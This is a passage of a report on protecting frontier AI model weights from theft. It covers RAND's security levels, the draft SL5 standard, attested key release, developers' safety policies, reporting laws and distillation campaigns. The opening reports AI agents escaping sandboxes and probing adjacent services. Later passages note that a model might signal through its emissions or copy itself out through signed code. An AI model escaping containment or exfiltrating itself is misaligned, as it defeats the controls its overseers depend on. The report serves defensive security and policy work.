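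Developers have less reason to be confident about the next generation. Claude Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Claude Opus 4 and scored 81% on Palisade's test, compared with 6% for the earlier model. The result on the patched sandbox is from April and was for an early snapshot. By July, OpenAI's agents were finding unknown flaws in the service next to their sandbox. The two environments were too different to compare directly, but a developer who wants to rely on the April result should first repeat the test with its newest model and allow it much more time.

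## How far security measures protect the weights

There are no reports that any of the agents that misbehaved in 2026 obtained a leading developer's weights. Whether a thief or a later model could do so depends on both the defences and the attacker, since measures that stop a lone hacker may barely slow down an intelligence service. RAND (2024) therefore described five classes of attacker and defined a security level to match each.

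### Five attackers and five levels

The classes differ mainly in people, time and money. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from the same organisation, reprint the definitions:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited training | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
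| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude resources a state already has, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. RAND warns against judging security by what a break-in would cost from scratch. A state can reuse its tools on many targets, so each further theft costs much less.

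RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Their resources differ, since a disgruntled researcher has little money and no gang but does have a pass and a login.

RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running hostile code, using stolen passwords, breaking the access controls, and going around them. The other five cover physical break-ins, tampering through suppliers, recruiting or coercing staff, access to supposedly unreachable networks and signals, and attacks specific to AI systems.

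RAND consulted 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, on how feasible each method was. They considered eight of the 38 methods feasible for states but out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker. They largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states. At the extremes, some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

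Public evidence can't easily settle that disagreement. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The feasibility scores also assume a victim with only SL1 protection. They indicate which attacks a company should worry about, but don't measure how often SL4 or SL5 would stop them. RAND relies on expert judgement for that, and cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

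### RAND's priorities

RAND named eight urgent priorities in 2024. It thought companies could achieve most of them within about a year and reported that frontier companies had not yet fully done so. One was to write a security plan that covered weight theft, and most of the others reduce a more specific risk.

Keeping fewer copies makes it less likely that a thief will find one that nobody is guarding, such as an old backup. Many of the other security measures depend on this, since a company can't watch copies it has lost track of. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new copy.

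Giving fewer people access leaves fewer for an attacker to bribe, threaten or impersonate. RAND's SL3 example allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a connection that returns little data. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of authorized people to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

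Such limits are easier to accept if researchers can do their jobs without reading the weights. Hardened interfaces are meant to make this possible, and they reduce the risk that someone with legitimate access, or an intruder using that person's account, will copy the weights. For work that requires more than asking the model questions, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a machine that returns a limited amount of data, for example at most one gigabyte per person per month.

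RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size, since a coarser or partial copy may still work well. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes:

one researcher: 100 GB ÷ 1 GB per month = 100 months

50 accounts together: 100 GB ÷ 50 GB per month = 2 months

A dishonest researcher acting alone would need more than eight years to copy the weights, but an intruder who had taken over 50 accounts, the number in RAND's example, would need two months. RAND also suggests capping everyone's combined output at less than 1% of the weights per year. For this model the cap would be less than ten gigabytes, which is below one researcher's yearly allowance, so a company couldn't use both limits.

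Insider programmes deal with the people who still have access, combining background checks with training to help employees recognise and report warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but a company that relied on it alone would miss many cases.

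Layered defences protect against flaws that nobody knows about yet. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, and if one layer fails its test, the whole system fails. By comparison, OpenAI began adding a second layer of network controls to its sandboxes only after its agents got out of them in July 2026.

Outside testing can find what a company's own staff have overlooked. RAND wants the testers to have the system's design, its code and an employee's login, because a real attacker may have all three. At SL4, RAND also recommends a program inside the protected area that repeatedly tries to contact the internet, and a team that starts from the server holding the weights and looks for a way out.

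RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that the most advanced measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. The SL5 Task Force formed the following year to speed this up. The task force predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, unless something changes, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

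Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the group's draft standard in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, frontier companies could put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

The assumed attacker, described in the last row of the table, has about 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. The main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, which would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

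That assumption matters because the public can't reach any part of the protected network, so a company couldn't use it to serve customers over the internet. The company would have to keep its best model to itself or run the public copies under weaker protection, and a thief would target those copies.

### A narrow way out

The network is air-gapped, so a thief on the internet has no connection to attack. Researchers inside the network send requests to a weight enclave and receive answers. If someone breaks into the wider network, or an AI agent escapes from a sandbox there, the enclave's boundary still protects the weights.

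In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe hardware that caps how much data can leave an enclave. They intend the cap to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. They call for other controls where the weights are not much larger than the answers people need.

The draft gives no figure for the cap, but RAND's SL4 example allows 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, that works out at:

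5% × 2 terabytes ÷ 365 days ≈ 274 megabytes per day

At four bytes per token, this is about 68 million tokens. If 1,000 employees shared them, each would get 68,000 tokens a day, or roughly 50,000 words, more than most people would want to read. But 10,000 AI agents would get only 6,800 tokens each, and an agent that wrote code all day could easily need more.

This is a problem for automated research, the main use the designers have in mind. The agents' model runs inside the enclave while their experiments run outside it, so every command they write has to cross the boundary. Compressing the text would reduce this traffic, perhaps by a factor of ten.

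Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the data leaving the enclave. A company could combine results before sending them out, or have the strong model write only a plan and let a weaker model outside carry it out. It could also remove the model's reasoning from its answers. But companies increasingly check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so they would have to run their monitors inside the enclave too.

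The experts RAND consulted disagreed about output caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption depends on how much of the work agents do. A cap also doesn't protect trade secrets small enough to fit in a conversation, such as a new training method, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to protect than weights.

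### Training across several sites

The cap most hinders a company that wants to train one model in several buildings. During training, each group of machines uses its share of the data to work out how the weights should change. The groups then combine these corrections, which are called gradients. A full set normally has one correction for each weight, so it is about as large as the model, and a cap that stops the weights from leaving a building will also stop the gradients.

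Each enclave has to be in a single building and cannot have a direct network connection to another enclave. Any transfer above the cap has to be made on encrypted disks.

Suppose a company trains a model in several buildings and updates its weights every ten seconds. Machines in the same building would combine their corrections at every update. If a courier carried disks of corrections between buildings once a day, each building would make 8,640 updates before it received the others' corrections, and by then their versions of the model might have drifted far apart.

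Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that some methods might work, for example reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with gradients exchanged by disk once a day. If training across sites isn't feasible, the company would need enough chips and electricity at one site for the whole training run.

The couriers would also carry disks large enough to hold the weights, which would bring back the risk of someone smuggling the weights out on a storage device. For its own version of SL5, RAND wanted any storage device leaving the isolated network to have room for at most 1% of the weights. The draft relies on encryption and physical safeguards instead.

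The team is unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. The rule might change if someone could show how. The wider network does use such links, each with two encryption devices from different manufacturers. This protects against a fault in one manufacturer's product, but not against a flaw in a cipher that both products use. Such a flaw is a real concern after the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026.

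### Signed code and safer chips

Machines in an enclave may run only code that the company has tested and signed. The signature is a cryptographic mark that the chip checks before running code, so an intruder can't simply install a program that reads out the weights.

These measures slow research. The draft bans interactive coding in enclaves, so nobody there can type a few lines, look at the result and try again. The ban would be particularly hard on people who study a model's inner workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often have to explore. Elsewhere on the network, people and AI agents may run experimental code that hasn't gone through full human review.

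Even approved operations could leak data if someone combined them in an unexpected way. Thiergart and colleagues report that current systems lack a defence against this. Two possible remedies are to have the chip check the order of the operations, or to allow only larger blocks of code that the company has verified as a whole. The researchers don't yet know whether either would be practical for ordinary AI work.

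The draft also sets stricter requirements for accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. In an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the main processor may be able to read the data on the accelerators. An SL5 accelerator would block such access, encrypt the data it sends to other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

Current chips don't fully protect the weights. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of their protection, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Designers have to build security features into a chip years before it reaches a data center, so a company that asks for them only when it needs them will be too late. Insisting on these features may also leave a company with fewer chips to choose from.

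### People and buildings

Narrow connections and signed code won't stop a technician from walking out with a disk. The draft therefore requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have the highest of five clearance levels. Two authorised people must also be present in the secure areas at all times. A corrupt employee would therefore need an accomplice. These rules take up staff time and delay work whenever the second person is unavailable.

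Staff at every clearance level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People with the highest clearance accept restrictions on what they can do after leaving. These measures would make it harder for a foreign service to plant or recruit someone, but they would also slow hiring and probably put off some good researchers.

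The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle highly classified material. They have shielding against radio waves, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Server racks in the enclaves need their own shielding to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

The shielding guards against spies who pick up the machines' emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to vary those emissions to send messages. Under the rules, staff must work in a special building without a phone or video calls, and the company must start construction years before it needs the protection.

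### What the draft leaves open

Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private vetting can be enough against this attacker or governments will have to help. They also ask whether companies can do the necessary monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Companies would certify their own buildings, and the draft doesn't settle how much assurance that would provide.

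Outside data is another weak point because an attacker could plant text that gives a model a hidden flaw during training. The draft requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area and scan it before letting it in, with people reviewing some or all of what the scanner flags. But the draft also says that even the best available methods can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, who might therefore influence the model without breaking into the network.

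Another gap is the lack of measures specific to misaligned AI. A model trying to copy itself out would face the same narrow connection as a human thief, but it runs on approved software by design, and it may write code that people later sign. If those people use AI to check the code, they will need good reason to trust that AI.

The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on June 4 but kept the version number 0.1.

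### Weights that only approved machines can unlock

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to a thief without the key. But a machine normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and an intruder may be able to read them then.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the machine's hardware, called a trusted execution environment. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that the protected area disables debugging tools, so nobody can use them to watch or alter the program. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software is running there, a process called attestation. A separate key server can require this statement before releasing the key to the weights.

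NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a strict check in which a change to the drivers, the inference software or certain settings changes the machine's attestation, and the machine doesn't get its production keys back until someone approves the new version. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, even the company that operates the machines should never see unencrypted weights. This reduces the risk from a hacked or dishonest data center, but it means that routine updates need approval.

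The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Irregular, a security company that worked on the paper with Anthropic, describes confidential computing as one part of a system for protecting weights. The paper discusses protecting the weights only during inference. A thief who finds an unencrypted backup doesn't need to attack the protected hardware.

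RAND proposed a stronger version for SL5: a sealed, tamper-proof device that would store the weights, allow only inference and limited fine-tuning, and have no function for getting the weights out. Such devices might let a company serve customers without exposing the weights, which the draft standard's isolated network can't do. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing example, and it was unclear how many of them could work together efficiently on a large model.

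A related problem arises when a developer lets a customer run a model in the customer's own data center. A contract can forbid copying, but the developer can't see what happens there. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such cases. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

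1. The customer's machine asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
2. The machine's hardware returns signed evidence that links the challenge to the software it is running.
3. The broker checks that the evidence is genuine, recent and not revoked.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the key in a form that only that running program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

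The challenge prevents a customer from passing the check once, changing the software, and then reusing the old evidence. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft published for comment in July, also covers this kind of replay. A developer using OPAQUE's standard can later withdraw access, but that wouldn't bring back weights already copied in unencrypted form.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the customer's program in a single ordinary process, with a placeholder key and synthetic evidence in place of real hardware evidence. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic check. A developer would still have to test the system on the machines it planned to use.

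The broker also can't detect when an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key and is using it elsewhere. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. This is a serious limitation for a standard meant to protect weights from the customer, who has the chips on site and plenty of time to attack them.

### Preventing, slowing, revealing and limiting a theft

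People often call all of these measures "weight security", but they do different things to a theft:

| Effect on a theft | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents it | Air gap, signed code, two-person approval | An unknown flaw, or two insiders working together |
| Slows it | Output caps, monthly data allowances | Better compression, or a thief who takes a disk |
| Reveals it | Access logs, decoy files, inference verification | Nobody follows up the alarm |
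| Limits the use of what was taken | Encryption, keys only for approved machines | The thief also gets the key, or copies the weights while they are decrypted |

The cap on data leaving an enclave slows a theft and, if it is low enough, prevents it in practice. Decoy files trigger an alarm when somebody opens them. RAND includes them at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

The measures in the last row work only while the weights stay encrypted. Neither RAND's study nor the draft standard describes a way to disable an unencrypted copy on a thief's own hardware, and RAND left how to limit harm after a theft outside the study's scope.

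No public test shows a full SL5 system withstanding an attack, and a realistic test would be hard to arrange. If a company hired 20 excellent hackers for six months at a cost of $5 million and they failed to steal the weights, that would be good evidence that the system met SL3 and some evidence that it met SL4. But the attacker that SL5 is supposed to stop has 50 times as many people and 200 times as much money, and can keep trying for years.

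Probably only the intelligence services of a few countries could imitate the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. RAND already expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. If an agency attacked a finished system for a year and failed to get the weights, that would be much better evidence that the weights are secure than a completed list of security measures.

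## Whether protection is adopted, and what it leaves exposed

No law requires an AI company to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. Each company chooses which attackers to prepare for, publishes as much of its plan as it likes and can change the plan later. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all changed their plans in 2026 or announced that they would.

### What the developers promise

Google has the clearest targets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Version 3.1, published on April 17, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability:

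| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Add to the expected harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation on a severe scale | SL2+ |
| Speed up AI development well beyond its historical rate | SL3 |
| Replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost | SL4 |

SL2+ is Google's addition to the scale. It combines RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as a higher bar than before.

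For biological and similar weapons, Google stops at SL2+ because the groups that would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But a more capable group could steal the weights and post them online, where anyone could use them, as happened with LLaMA.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises less about security levels. In version 3.4, in force since July 8, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It expects that models able to stand in for the world's few leading weapons specialists, or to automate AI research, will need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". However, it recommends this level for the whole industry and says it can't commit to meeting it alone.

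Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic would have paused development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The company replaced that promise with a weaker one in February 2026. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

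Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when all its close competitors can make such a case and Anthropic can't yet. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic had already narrowed its security target in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Its standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft.

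### Goals with dates

Other plans have become more ambitious. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. By January 1, it wants to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. On October 19, it added goals for the physical security of its data centers.

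Anthropic also reported that day on two experimental projects. For the first, it built a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security to find out how much the security would slow people down. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions, shows that the first phase was due on May 15 and was later moved to September 30. When Anthropic moved the date, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had done little about the matching physical controls.

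The second project is a prototype of inference verification, which Rinberg and colleagues proposed for catching hidden data in a model's answers. Anthropic wants to use it for a different purpose, to check that nobody has altered or replaced the model. The prototype runs on live traffic. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the token traffic inside its systems, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. A company can evidently run such checks on a busy service, but it is unknown whether this one would catch someone stealing the model's weights.

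The schedule is tight. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research, a capability for which it recommends SL4, as soon as early 2027. Its own list of improvements is due in July 2027, and the company describes its roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

OpenAI's protection is the hardest of the three to assess. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company would revise its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, and introduce security safeguards earlier in a model's development. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was "further controlling access to model weights", but it did not describe the new controls or name a target security level.

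OpenAI's new rules on monitoring are more specific. For its Astra models, which it thinks may have critical hacking abilities, the automated monitoring it introduced for training and tests must also cover everyday work with tools. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Such rules might have helped in July.

### Security that depends on rivals

Google and Anthropic both say that strong protection is worth much less if only one company adopts it. Google also says it may lower its recommended level of protection if similar models are publicly available with weaker security, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

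A made-up example shows why the argument has some force. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model gets out is:

nobody improves: 1 − (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 66%

one company cuts its risk to 5%: 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 53%

all three cut their risk to 5%: 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

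A company that acts alone pays the full cost of its security and reduces the risk to everyone else by 13 percentage points. If all three companies act, the risk falls by 52 percentage points.

The example also shows the weakness of the argument, because 13 points still matters. Models are also rarely equal. If one company is clearly ahead, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and other companies' poor security doesn't excuse its own. A rule that lets each company relax its security when another does can also bring all of them down to the level of the least careful. Many companies could set that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies even before the 2026 revisions, and some developers have none.

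### What outsiders have checked

None of these documents is evidence of how secure any company's weights are today. In the best-known outside judgement, RAND said in 2024 that frontier companies had not fully carried out its most urgent recommendations. Since then, no outsider seems to have published a test of which RAND security level Google, Anthropic or OpenAI has reached.

The frameworks leave most judgements to the companies. The analysis of Google's version 3.1 called the update an improvement but criticised it for relying on internal judgement with "limited external accountability". Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. A separate yearly review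 checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly so that attackers don't learn about its defences. But a government agency could test a company's security and publish only the level the company had reached, which would reveal very little to attackers.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest security can comply by describing it accurately and keeping to that description.

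SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore discover that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and was quietly using it, and have no duty under this clause to report the theft.

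New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They should keep a register of every device and place where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights, and guard against self-exfiltration by a model. Such a register would make an unexpected copy easier to recognise if somebody came across it.

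The code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident whether or not anybody gets hurt. Signatories have five days to send a first report. But the code is voluntary, and a developer can try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### A deadline that starts with discovery

In all three places, the time limit starts when the company learns of the incident. Suppose a spy copies a model's weights on January 1, and the company notices after 122 days, the median for the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated. It is then May 3:

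| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, if the theft qualifies | 72 hours | May 6 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | May 8 |
| SB 53, if somebody has died or been injured | 15 days | May 18 |

The differences between these deadlines are small compared with the four months before them. If the company never notices, the reporting rule never requires it to report anything.

A duty to report thefts can give a company a reason not to look hard for them, since a theft it doesn't discover causes it no embarrassment. The rules partly address this. California requires large developers to explain how they identify critical incidents, and the EU code asks for security measures as well as reports. A more direct remedy would be to require regular simulated thefts and have companies report how many they caught. This would give regulators some evidence of how well detection works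 before a real theft happens.

### Standards still in draft

Government standards could eventually give such laws more substance. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until September 25. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and lists the main threats and some possible solutions.

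Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as groundwork for later guidelines. They cover only the computing systems and leave buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies unless another rule requires it.

Less is public about a standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NIST (2026) programme for a workshop on July 22 and 23 lists talks on both, and on the draft SL5 standard, but gives only their titles. An agreed SL3 standard might be the most useful of the three in the near term, because it would let an auditor check a company against a target the company could reach.

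### Learning from the answers

Even if the weights were perfectly secure, a model's answers would still be exposed, because the company sells those answers. A competitor can collect them in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller versions, but distilling another company's model usually breaks the terms of use.

American officials have complained about this repeatedly. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April accusation by the White House and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already blamed several Chinese companies. The most detailed complaint is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8. The agencies named six companies and accused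 them of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Period | US models or products named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | 4 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | 6 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 9 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | At least 2 |

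According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, anyone can now download a model with some of Claude Fable 5's capabilities, although nobody stole its weights.

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Four of the accused companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI) had not commented when the story appeared.

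Some details in the warning are inconsistent. According to the warning, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, months after the first version of R1 came out. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions, or their dates may be wrong. The list for Moonshot AI also includes a GPT model whose weights OpenAI had published openly. These problems don't refute the general charge, which the American companies have also made, but they are a reason not to rely on every entry.

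### Why weight security does not stop distillation

Distillation needs far less data than copying weights. The agencies give no exact total, but ten billion tokens at four bytes each would come to 40 gigabytes. That is 4% of the terabyte of text that Rinberg estimates OpenAI produces in a day, and the campaigns lasted for months. An egress limit low enough to stop them would also stop the company's ordinary business. Inference verification wouldn't help either, because the model did produce the answers.

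The defender has to look at customers instead. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could plausibly need. They also want providers to share what they find, since a distiller can spread its requests over many services. Their most aggressive suggestion is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Honest customers who were wrongly suspected would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

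Distilling a model, which means training another model on its answers, yields less than stealing its weights. The distiller learns only what the answers reveal and still needs a capable model and the chips to train it. Someone who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that the owner normally blocks.

Outsiders also can't distill a model that isn't available to them, such as the main model in OpenAI's July incident, which was never meant for release. Stealing the weights of such a model is one of the few ways a competitor can catch up quickly, so securing them matters more than securing the weights of a model that anyone can query for a monthly fee.

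### Know-how

A competitor can also learn how a developer trains its models. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined how companies could protect algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They identified 44 ways to obtain such insights, compared with the 38 that RAND had listed for weights. Both lists have nine categories.

The form of the secret matters more than the number of methods. A company can store its weights in a few guarded places, but an insight may be in source code, a planning document, a chat message and the memories of twenty employees. Some insights can be passed on in a few lines of code or a short conversation. A page of text is about four kilobytes, so a two-terabyte model is some 500 million times as large as a one-page description of the method that improved it. Defences that rely on the size of the weights therefore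 do not protect such insights.

The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. They propose five cumulative levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights:

| Insight security level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Good ordinary company security and access based on need |
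| 3 | Formal classification of secrets, separate network areas, checks on insiders and suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication |

The top levels might take years of preparation and government help. They would also change what it is like to do research. Scientists make progress partly by hearing about each other's results, so a company that stops them from talking may lose more from slower research than it would have lost from a leak. The researchers therefore leave each company to decide which insights are worth protecting.

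Even strict rules can't erase what people remember. An engineer who moves to a competitor may sincerely try to keep old secrets and still know which approaches aren't worth trying. When Linwei Ding copied Google documents, the uploads left records, but the logs would have shown nothing if he had memorised the main ideas instead.

Stolen weights and stolen insights into training help different people. A criminal group with a few servers can run a copied model but can do little with a better way to train one. A state or a large company with its own data centers might prefer the insight, which it could use for every later model.

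### A lead of a few months

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind its July incident. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore prevents others from having a model of that quality for only a limited time.

How far open models lag behind a company's own affects how much a slow theft matters. If open models were six months behind, a thief who needed the 200 days in Rinberg and colleagues' example would end up with a model no better than those already available for free. On this view, a company only has to make theft take longer than open models take to catch up.

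The reasoning works well for commercial secrets. For a dangerous ability, though, a delay of months can be valuable, because defenders can repair software, stock medicines or replace weak encryption before criminals have the same tools. A theft on the first day would take away all of that time. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it. Under its framework, Google accepts SL2+ for models that could help with major cyberattacks on the assumption that society will adapt in this way.

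The gap would shrink if distillation became easier, and would grow if the developers of open models stopped publishing their best work. It is also wider than it appears in public comparisons, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, and a thief who took one of those would gain more than a few months.
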